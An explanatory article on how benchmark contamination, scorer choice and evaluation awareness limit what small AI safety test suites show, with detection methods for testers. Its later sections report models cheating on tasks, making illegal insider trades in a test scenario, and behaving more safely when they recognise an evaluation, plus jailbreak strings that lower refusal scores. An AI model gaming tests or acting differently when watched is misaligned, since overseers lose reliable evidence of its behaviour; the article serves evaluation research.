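# Benchmark contamination and the validity of small AI safety test suites

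## What a small safety test suite is and what makes it valid

A safety test suite for language models, also called a benchmark, is a fixed set of prompts with a scorer and a rule for turning the scored answers into a result. Most of the prompts ask for something a model should decline, such as bomb-making instructions. The result is usually a percentage, such as a refusal rate (the share of harmful prompts the model declines) or an unsafe rate (the share of its answers the scorer marks as unsafe). Several of the best-known suites hold only a few hundred prompts, written by a handful of people.

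People who did not help write the prompts then rely on the scores. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five suites into a public leaderboard at Stanford University. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used the leaderboard to compare six developers. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84.

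### From one prompt to a percentage

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a simple suite of 100 short English prompts, 20 in each of five areas of harm, that models should refuse in nearly any application. One prompt asks for a spear phishing email, a fraudulent message aimed at a particular victim. The researchers sent the prompt to a model, and three trained annotators each marked whether the reply was unsafe, following written guidelines rather than their own views of what counts as unsafe. The researchers then used the majority label.

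The team counted the unsafe labels and divided by 100, so one usable phishing email adds one percentage point to a model's overall unsafe rate and five points to its rate for scams and fraud, which has only 20 prompts. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had an unsafe rate of 49% overall and 65% on scams and fraud, while Claude 2.1 had 0% on both. The rates also depend on the set-up. When the team added a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) that urged care, the average unsafe rate over 15 models fell from 25% to 16%.

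Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the same kind of calculation as a formula:

rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here N is the number of test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt xᵢ, and c is 1 if the answer carries out the harmful behaviour y and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the difficulty is in c, the scorer. It can be a human, a keyword rule that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry", or a model judge (a second language model that grades answers against a rubric).

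A scorer need not return only 0 or 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a model judge decide whether an answer is a refusal and then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and compute:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a model writes a phishing email that reads well but is too vague to use. If the judge gives it 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness, it scores 0.5, the average of the rescaled values 0.25 and 0.75. Under a keyword rule, it gets the full score of 1 because it contains no apology.

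A suite's result can depend mostly on its scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the prompts and scorers of five suites, then applied every scorer to the same stored answers for each set of prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97% of the answers to that suite's own prompts unsafe. The scorer from another suite, JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful detail and rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

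The next part of a test suite is the rule that combines the scored answers. For the HELM leaderboard, Kaiyom and colleagues average two model judges' scores for each answer, then average across the five suites. The bias suite is multiple-choice and needs no judge. Grok-4's overall score of 0.84 is an average that includes 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.40 on HarmBench.

### Seven published suites

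A few suites recur in research on this problem, and they test different things. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT supply harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests. Most of its prompts are safe but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

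| Suite | Year | Prompts | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 817 | University of Oxford, OpenAI |
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Andy Zou and colleagues |
| XSTest | 2023 | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | Bocconi University, Oxford, Stanford |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2023 | 100 | Patronus AI, Oxford, Bocconi |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510, of which 400 are text only | University of Illinois, Center for AI Safety and others |
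| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | University of California, Berkeley |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 harmful, 100 benign | University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL, Sony AI |

If a suite is defined by its prompts, scorer and rule, the name HarmBench covers more than one suite. The HELM leaderboard launched with 321 HarmBench prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.17.0, by which time the number was 400. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM puts each request to the model directly and grades the responses with its own judges, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in jailbreak attacks and uses a classifier that its makers trained.

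The suites also share material. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it. About a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench. Good scores on two related suites are therefore weaker evidence than good scores on two unrelated ones.

### Three ways of being small

Safety test suites vary widely in size. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes 43,090 test items. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found 42 with a thousand entries or fewer, the smallest with 40 prompts. Most of those 42 cover a narrow subject and were written by the datasets' creators.

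A test suite can be small because it has few authors, few prompts or little money, and these problems have different remedies. TruthfulQA has the most prompts in the table, but three people wrote all 817 questions and also judged the models' answers. Having few authors leads to author bias. The same people decide what counts as harm, how to word requests and where to set the threshold, so if they share a blind spot, another thousand prompts from them will have it too.

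Having few prompts also makes chance a larger part of the score and leaves whole areas of the harm untested. The raw count can overstate how much a suite tests, since near-duplicates add little. A language model generated AdvBench's 520 prompts, for example, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions.

A small budget limits a test suite mainly in how its answers are scored. StrongREJECT spent its whole $2,500 labelling budget on five people, who rated 1,361 answers to 60 of the prompts. Running a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts and grading the answers with a model judge cost less than $1. At those prices, almost any small team will choose the judge and will have few human labels to check it against. Adding prompts is cheap but would not make up for the missing labels.

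Despite these limits, small teams build suites partly for speed. Vidgen and colleagues argue for simple, inexpensive tests as a first check, and 100 prompts are enough to find a model that fails badly. Small teams can also take up a new risk before anyone organises a large project on it. In the review of 144 datasets, suites on a single aspect of safety first appear in 2022, and by 2024 they made up 15 of that year's 59 datasets.

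Independence from developers may be the best reason for small test suites. Teams made up entirely of academic or nonprofit researchers produced 69 of the 144 datasets, while purely industrial teams produced 30. Kaiyom and colleagues describe the tests that developers choose to report as generally narrow and idiosyncratic. Outsiders with a few hundred prompts can change what a company does. The XSTest team found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of 250 safe prompts when it used its original system prompt, which Meta withdrew in response to this and other criticism. The team also showed Mistral how its model answered the unsafe prompts, and Mistral soon added a notice that the model was unmoderated and offered a guarded alternative.

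### An invented example

The following suite is invented and small in all three senses. Three authors want to know whether language models help with fraud. They choose 30 topics, such as a fake charity appeal or a forged invoice, and word each request in five ways, which makes 150 prompts. They publish the 100 prompts on 20 of the topics and keep the 50 on the other 10 private. One model judge scores every answer to produce the unsafe rate.

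Suppose that a model refuses all 100 published prompts. What may the authors say about it?

### Validity belongs to a claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a claim that someone draws from a score, so a suite can be more valid for a modest claim than for an ambitious one. Stewart and colleagues divide such an inference into the data, the claim, and the warrant that connects them. A broader claim from the same data needs a stronger warrant.

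The claim "the model refused these 100 prompts" depends on little more than the judge having recognised refusals correctly. It holds even if these exact prompts were in the training data and the model learned to refuse them.

The claim "The model refuses requests of this kind" covers prompts that nobody has tested. Even if the 100 prompts were independent random draws from all requests for help with fraud, a model that complied with 3% of such requests would still refuse all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the invented suite has only 20 published topics, each worded five ways. If the five wordings of a topic always succeed or fail together, the suite amounts to 20 draws, and a model that complied on 14% of topics would also refuse every prompt about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The topics were not chosen at random either, so no calculation of this sort can establish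 how often the model would comply with fraud requests in general.

Wording can matter a great deal, too. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models HarmBench requests with and without an automatically generated string of characters that works as a jailbreak. Scores fell by 25.9% on average with the string attached, although the harm in the requests was the same. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625. A suite's developers have to decide and state whether "requests of this kind" includes the disguised ones.

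A small test suite cannot show that a model is safe, because safety also covers other harms, other languages, long conversations and the consequences of the model's answers. In figures that the Future of Life Institute published, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.47 on HarmBench, so a near-perfect result on one set of harmful requests did not carry over to another. Makers of these suites usually acknowledge this limit. Vidgen and colleagues write that a result of 0% unsafe shows only that the test found no risks. Readers are less careful, and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, object that the field's language conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. The word "safety" is also part of the problem, since about half of the 445 benchmarks that Bean, Hafner and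 colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Measuring what matters* test abstract things such as harmlessness without a clear and uncontested definition.

A failure is much easier to interpret than a pass. A model that explains how to make a bomb when someone asks in one plain sentence has a safety problem, even if its other 99 answers are safe. This difference is a large part of the case for small suites.

Stewart and colleagues take a stricter notion of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. On his account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This makes validity a fact about the test, and it raises the possibility that no single tendency to refuse harmful requests determines a model's refusal rate. On either account, construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after.

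### A test can repeat perfectly and still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A keyword rule is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but this means it also repeats its errors. Chao and colleagues compared such a rule with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time on the 200 jailbreak examples in the set. The rule agreed with the expert majority on 56% of the full set, and it marked 64% of the harmless answers as successful jailbreaks.

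Souly and colleagues used keyword matching to rank 17 jailbreaks by effectiveness. This ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so the jailbreaks that people judged more effective tended to rank lower. Their explanation is that jailbreaks which overcome a model's refusals also tend to make it less capable. The model then gives a useless answer without apologising, and keyword matching counts it as a success.

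Even a careful human scorer can produce consistent but misleading scores if the definition being applied is too loose. In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect truthfulness score on every run. They recognized this problem and scored informativeness as well. Refusal rates have a similar problem, since a model that refuses everything gets 100%, so XSTest and JailbreakBench include prompts that a model should answer.

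## What counts as contamination in a safety test

Contamination occurs when a test item, or information tied to it, reaches the model in a way that lets it score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. This can happen when a developer trains the model on the test, knowingly or not.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats earlier access to a test as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed ability. The same training data can therefore contaminate a test for one claim but not for another. If a model was trained on the invented suite's request for a fake charity appeal, together with a refusal, its score is weaker evidence that it recognises fraud, because it may only have learned to refuse that particular sentence.

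### Five routes into a score

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, based on when the information arrived and what it was about. In four of them, the information arrived during training and was about the item, the material behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern that the items follow. In the fifth, it arrived during the test itself. The typical remedy for one type does not remove the next.

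| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy it survives | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | None | Keeping items private; removing them from training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | Keeping items private | Tracking sources; items that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | Tracking sources | Items about matters still open when training data ends |
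| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Writing new items after training data ends | Changing an item's surface but not what it tests; generating fresh items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Every remedy on the training side | Isolating the system; reviewing transcripts |

Most of the examples Angulo and colleagues give come from tests of ability, but each type of contamination has a counterpart in safety testing. The simplest type is direct contamination, as when someone scrapes the 100 published fraud prompts from the web and they end up in a training set. Angulo and colleagues also count paraphrases and translations as direct, because their criterion is whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. Rewording matters in practice because searches for shared strings of words miss it. They cite an experiment in which training on reworded test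 items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

As an example of derivative contamination, suppose the three authors base their 50 private prompts on a regulator's public collection of scam letters. Nobody outside the team has seen the prompts, but the letters and the regulator's warnings are on the web. A model may then refuse because it recognises a particular letter. Angulo and colleagues expect this problem in fields where experts must document the truth publicly before anyone can build a test on it, such as law, cybersecurity and clinical genetics.

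Temporal contamination can occur only when a test item involves an outcome that becomes known later. For example, an item might contain early advertising for an investment scheme and ask the model to write more of it. At first, only someone who checked the promised returns would recognize the fraud. Once newspapers expose the scheme, any model trained on the coverage can refuse just because it recognizes the name. Tracing the item's sources would not reveal the problem, because the advertisements predate the coverage. Plain refusal suites mostly avoid this type of contamination because requests such as one for a phishing email don't depend on a later outcome.

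Distributional contamination is probably the most serious kind for small suites, because their few authors tend to write alike. If all 150 fraud prompts are short, blunt orders that name a crime, a model trained on thousands of similar orders may refuse anything in that form but still help when the same request comes in a long, friendly email from a supposed marketing manager. Angulo and colleagues' evidence comes from mathematics, where models that did well on newly written word problems often failed once researchers renamed the people, altered the numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

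One proposal is for testers to choose a set of changes to the test items before scoring, then report results on both the original and the changed items, with uncertainty intervals. A difference beyond chance is evidence of distributional contamination but does not prove it, because the items might have been a poor measure whatever was in the training data.

Acquired contamination affects systems with access to something outside their weights, such as files or a search engine. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) might search for the wording of a fraud prompt, find the suite's web page, see that the prompt is on a list of harmful requests, and decline. The main protection is to isolate the system from the network, though an incident in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues draw no conclusion from that single case about how often isolation fails.

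Acquired contamination depends on the model, its tools and the settings of a particular run, so the makers of a suite cannot rule it out in advance. Whoever runs the test has to check for it and report the result. Telling the model not to look for answers does not count as a control, because it relies on the system under test to obey. A chat model that answers single prompts without tools cannot look up answers during the test.

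### How much privacy protects

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that holding a test set out, meaning keeping it private, prevents direct contamination but none of the other four types. This is partly true by definition, since they use the effect of privacy to decide what counts as direct. The claim also seems slightly too strong. An agent cannot find a private prompt on the web unless someone posts it, so privacy also blocks one route to acquired contamination.

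A private split does not fully solve contamination, though people often treat it as if it does. In the invented suite, the private prompts cover new topics, but the same three people wrote them with the same habits, so a model that has learned to refuse prompts because of their style will refuse these too. Privacy is also easy to lose. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces.

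### What published reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents to find out whether other people could apply the five types and how much published documents disclose about them. The sample included 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme graded eight kinds of disclosure for the first capability score in each document, one for each contamination type and three on other matters. They graded each as fully stated, partly stated, absent or not applicable.

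The two coders agreed poorly on the 29 documents used to compare them. Kappa, which measures agreement between two coders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 over the eight kinds of disclosure, with a median of 0.21. One coder graded five documents a second time and reached 0.84 against their own earlier grades, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation for the low figures. This evidence is limited because the other coder did not regrade any documents.

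Some of the low kappas understate how well the coders agreed. On derivative and distributional contamination, they gave the same grade to 79% of documents, but nearly every grade was "absent", and kappa falls towards zero when one answer dominates. The coders did often disagree about acquired contamination, giving the same grade to only 55% of documents. Ten of the 18 disagreements were over whether the question applied at all.

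Disclosure was rare. None of the 38 documents that stayed in the audit addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully described a check for direct contamination, and none did so for derivative contamination. For the scores that the coders examined, none of the 12 system cards mentioned direct contamination at all.

The audited scores measured capability, so the audit does not establish how well the makers of safety suites report contamination, but it suggests that readers will usually find no information about it. Angulo and colleagues offer a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is often the only honest answer for an outsider testing a closed model. For the fraud suite, the three authors could write "unknown" for direct contamination and explain that they cannot inspect the developer's training data.

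### When the right answer is always a refusal

A leaked refusal suite reveals the same answer, to refuse, for every harmful request, whereas a leaked mathematics test reveals a different answer for each question. In the safety training data in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, the target response to every harmful request is a refusal drawn at random from 20 stock sentences, such as "I can't assist with that." The data also contains two benign requests for each harmful one, so a model trained on it has to learn which requests to refuse, and the wording of the refusal hardly matters.

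When a safety test has no answer key, a leak distorts the results through the prompts. If the 100 published fraud prompts are in the training data, the model can learn to refuse those particular strings. Some safety tests do have an answer key, such as the multiple-choice bias suite on the HELM leaderboard, and a leak affects them much as it affects a mathematics test.

Developers ordinarily make a model safe by collecting harmful requests it should decline, pairing them with refusals and training on the pairs. This is accepted practice, but it is hard to distinguish from what a dishonest developer would do to pass a refusal test.

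### Teaching or contamination

Training on AdvBench is hard to classify because it can be both teaching and contamination. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every AdvBench request and then reports a refusal rate of 100%. The training may well have made the model safer on requests that nobody has tested, but the AdvBench score can no longer show whether it did.

Developers still have a good reason to train on the prompts. Anyone can paste a published harmful request into a chatbot, so a model that complies has a real defect. A wrong answer to a published mathematics problem is harmless by comparison. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a blog post, recommends excluding widely circulated safety prompts from training wherever possible. This would protect the tests, but it could also leave known defects unfixed. It seems better for developers to fix the defects,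 disclose that they trained on the prompts, and stop using the score as evidence of how the model handles other requests.

Developers can also contaminate a test without copying it. Angulo and colleagues count contamination as direct if keeping the test private would have prevented it, so training on reworded AdvBench requests still qualifies. The same rule seems to cover a developer who never trains on AdvBench but checks the model's score every week and uses the failures to choose what training data to add. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects this sort of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

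At the other end, a developer who has never looked at AdvBench writes thousands of new harmful requests to train a model. This is plainly teaching, even if the requests happen to sound like AdvBench's. But the model may still have learned to recognise a style of asking for harm rather than harm itself, which would be distributional contamination.

Two changes to the prompts help show whether a model has learned to recognize harm or only the style of the test prompts. One is to rewrite a harmful request in a different style, for example by putting the request for a forged invoice into a chatty message from a bookkeeper. The other is to keep the style but remove the harm, for example with a blunt order to write a fake invoice for a school play. A model that has learned about fraud should refuse the bookkeeper and help with the play. If it does the reverse, it has learned the style. XSTest already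 includes safe prompts of the second kind.

Research practice partly addresses this problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on bare refusals, on reasons for refusing, or on both. Its main safety tests were AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, both sets of direct unsafe requests. It then added HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench, and found that leaving out the refusal statement did not consistently increase harmful compliance.

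Testing on more suites makes it less likely that familiarity with one of them explains the result. JailbreakBench helps little because it shares requests with AdvBench and HarmBench. WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench help more because they vary how people phrase a request. Contamination also distorts the comparison between training methods less than it distorts any single refusal rate. If all the models had the same earlier exposure to AdvBench, their scores would tend to rise together, which would leave much of the difference between them intact. This is less true if the scores are so close to 100% that they leave no room for a difference.

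### Can exposure lower a safety score?

So far, exposure has only made a model look safer. In principle, it could also make a model look less safe, because text on the web does not always pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. A research paper about bad behaviour may print the prompt next to an example of a model behaving badly, and a model trained on that page could learn to reproduce the behaviour. The definition of contamination used here covers only inflated scores, so "exposure" is the better word for an effect in either direction.

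A post by Aithos reports an effect of this kind. It uses a scenario, published in November 2023, in which a model acting as an assistant has the chance to trade illegally on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 rewordings with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran every prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the trade.

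Alibaba's Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published wording and almost never with the much shorter or much longer versions. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs with the published wording and almost never with the much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade with any version. Aithos attributes these failures to blind spots that exposure to the published prompt may have created or worsened.

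The experiment shows that wording matters, but its evidence about exposure is weak. Aithos inferred exposure only from each model's training cutoff date, and some of those dates are community estimates. Qwen 3 also failed at similar rates on rewordings close to the original in length, so length or structure could explain the failures at least as well as memory of a particular text. Claude Haiku 3 and some other older models showed a milder version of the same pattern, though Haiku 3's training data should not have included the prompt.

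For the older models, Aithos suggests that the published prompt happens to be unusually good at bringing out the behaviour. This could also explain the Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 results, even if those models had never been exposed to the prompt. We would expect this pattern if researchers publish the wording that worked for them, since most rewordings would then work less well. And with only one scenario, even a clear effect might not extend to other prompts.

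A direct test would train two copies of an open model on the same data, except that only one copy's data would include the prompt. A third copy could be trained on the prompt with refusals attached, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the text around it. Until someone runs such an experiment, the idea that exposure lowers scores is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence behind it. Because of that possibility, a poor result on a famous prompt may not represent how a model handles similar requests.

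### Recognising a test without having seen it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the test item or anything related to it. Keeping prompts private doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise even a new prompt as a test if it is oddly neat or offers a temptation that real users seldom would.

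Angulo and colleagues exclude evaluation awareness from their taxonomy, arguing that it conveys no information about the answer. That is true of a mathematics test, where recognising the exam does not help solve the problems, but it is less convincing for a refusal suite. A model that recognises a safety test has a very good clue that the right answer is to refuse. Contamination and evaluation awareness still need separate names because they have different remedies, but both can inflate scores in safety testing.

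Frontier models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its findings on oversight in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't measure how often the thought changed what the model did.

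Even the frequency of test awareness may become harder to measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. A model's written reasoning is one of the main places where testers find signs of awareness, so a model that recognises a test without writing so would look unaware.

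In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the safety results for test awareness.

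*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that peralice calls very tentative, reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat on its task. The model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

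In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it a false one moved the success rate in opposite directions.

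The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The line that peralice added described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which comes close to stating its purpose. What a model guesses about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. A wrong guess could explain why awareness sometimes makes a model look less safe than it is in use, and Hsu and Arnesen did find the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

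A fixed set of prompts cannot reveal a gap between a model's behaviour on the test and its behaviour elsewhere unless someone compares the two. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists fixed evaluations as only one of its methods, alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment.

Researchers could run a smaller comparison with the fraud suite by keeping the wording of each request fixed and varying only the signs of a test around it. For example, they could place the request among ordinary office tasks or add a line that announces a fraud benchmark. If the model refuses with the announcement and complies without it, memory of the requests cannot be the whole explanation, because the requests are the same in both conditions.

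## Detecting contamination when there are few prompts

The checks a tester can run depend on their access to the model and its training data. A developer can search its training data for the test prompts. Outsiders who download an open model can read the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) and look for signs that it was trained on the prompts. With a closed model, outsiders usually see only its answers.

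Most of these methods come from research on question answering and coding, where a test may have a thousand items or more and each item has its own answer. Safety suites are harder to check because they have fewer, shorter prompts, and the desired answer to nearly all of them is a refusal.

### Searching for shared wording

The oldest method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The searcher slides a window of n tokens along each prompt and looks up every window in the training data. A common score, which goes back to OpenAI's work on GPT-3 in 2020, is:

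score = (tokens of the prompt inside a matching window) / (all tokens of the prompt)

A prompt counts as contaminated if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four scores of this kind on 13 benchmarks. To see whether the flagged items mattered, they subtracted a model's result on the unflagged items from its result on the whole benchmark. The most useful score counted only the longest match, because short matches with unrelated documents can otherwise add up to a high score. Using windows longer than eight tokens or ignoring strings that occur only once in the training data missed contamination that raised results.

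Short prompts give such a search little text to match. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports that HarmBench's 400 text prompts have a median length of 17 tokens and that the shortest has 6. A 17-token prompt contains only five 13-token windows, and changing any one of its nine middle tokens stops all five from matching. The same prompt contains ten 8-token windows, and no single-token change affects them all. But an 8-token match may be a phrase like "write an email that asks the customer to", which also occurs in plenty of innocent text.

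### An overlap audit from July 2026

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how well its refusals survive later training. They ended the pretraining of one version of their model with a safety corpus of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques. They had assembled the corpus themselves, so they could compare its source data with the prompts in their three refusal tests.

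| Test | Prompts | Overlapping prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails overlaps, 185 were exact matches, because the safety corpus drew on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and rated answers.

Lu and colleagues excluded the overlapping prompts from their main results, which left 804 prompts for BeaverTails, and relied mostly on the other two tests. On the cleaned prompts, the refusal rate of the version trained on safety text still fell 8.2 percentage points less during later training than that of a version trained on ordinary web text.

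The overlap does not seem to have inflated refusal rates by itself, since the safety-text version refused no more often than the web-text version before that later training. A count of overlapping prompts therefore measures exposure but doesn't show whether the exposure raised a score.

The audit covered only the safety corpus. The model had already trained on about 49 billion tokens of other text, and it later trained on instruction data that included refusals. The low count for AdvBench therefore doesn't rule out that the model trained on AdvBench prompts elsewhere. All the versions shared this other data, so the comparison between them is still fair.

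### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, studied training texts that match a test item in meaning but not in wording, which n-gram searches miss. They call these texts semantic duplicates and the resulting problem soft contamination. They looked for duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A language model then judged which of the training texts closest to each test item were real duplicates. The team checked the model's judgments against 190 examples that they labelled by hand.

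The search covered all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, yet it found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a coding test, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of contest programming problems. Checking only the closest text for each CodeForces problem lowered the figure to 28.4%, so the result depends heavily on how far one searches. The team also found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, although Olmo's developers had used standard filters and reported ZebraLogic scores.

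Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on duplicates of half the items in each test. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. On MBPP, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the duplicated half and 2 on the other half, while reworded duplicates raised it by 9 points on the duplicated half and 7 on the other. Texts that were only similar to the test items added almost nothing. The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so the models got better at one kind of test item without gaining much broader skill.

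These experiments measured reasoning and coding, and the gains might be larger or smaller for refusals. But a developer's safety training data almost certainly contains semantic duplicates of prompts in the invented fraud suite, because people have asked for phishing emails in so many ways. An embedding search would find them, but it would not show whether training on them counts as teaching or contamination.

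### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random identifier that the makers of a test put in every file they publish. Model developers can search for it to find these files and remove them before training. Outsiders can check a trained model by giving it the first half of the string and seeing whether it produces the second half.

The check is more sensitive when the tester has access to token probabilities. The tester can then compare the canary's probability with the probabilities of, say, 999 other random strings in the same format. If the model was not trained on the canary, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the canary will be the most probable of the 1,000 strings.

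Canaries suit small suites well because the strength of the evidence they provide does not depend on the number of prompts. But the string is attached to the file rather than to each prompt, so someone who pastes the 100 fraud prompts into the appendix of a paper will probably leave it out. A model can also learn the string from a web page that quotes it without any of the prompts.

### Likelihood and membership tests

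Membership tests estimate whether a text was in a model's training data from how well the model predicts it. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, since a text the model wasn't trained on should contain some that it predicts badly. The zlib ratio adjusts for how much a standard program can compress the text, so that a simple text isn't mistaken for a memorised one.

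Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested all three methods on models with known training data. They measured how well each separated familiar datasets from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Plain log-probability scored 76%, Min-K% 79% and the zlib ratio 90%. Their own method, CoDeC, scored 99.9%.

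CoDeC relies on an observation about examples. If a dataset is new to a model, seeing one item usually helps it predict another. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra item tends to get in the way. The procedure for a suite of N prompts is:

1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in prompt xᵢ on its own.
2. Put another prompt from the suite in front of it and compute the average for xᵢ again.
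3. Subtract the first number from the second to get Δ(xᵢ).
4. Report the share of prompts for which the difference is negative:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

Zawalski and colleagues found that 100 examples gave stable scores, which makes CoDeC one of the few methods practical for a small suite. They suggest estimating uncertainty by treating each example as an independent trial. For 100 independent prompts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If the fraud suite's 20 published topics are the independent units, the margin is about 22 points.

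A high CoDeC score does not prove that a suite was in the training data, because training on closely related text raises it too. This limitation is serious for safety tests because ordinary safety training on thousands of other harmful requests could give the fraud suite a high score even if no developer had ever used the suite.

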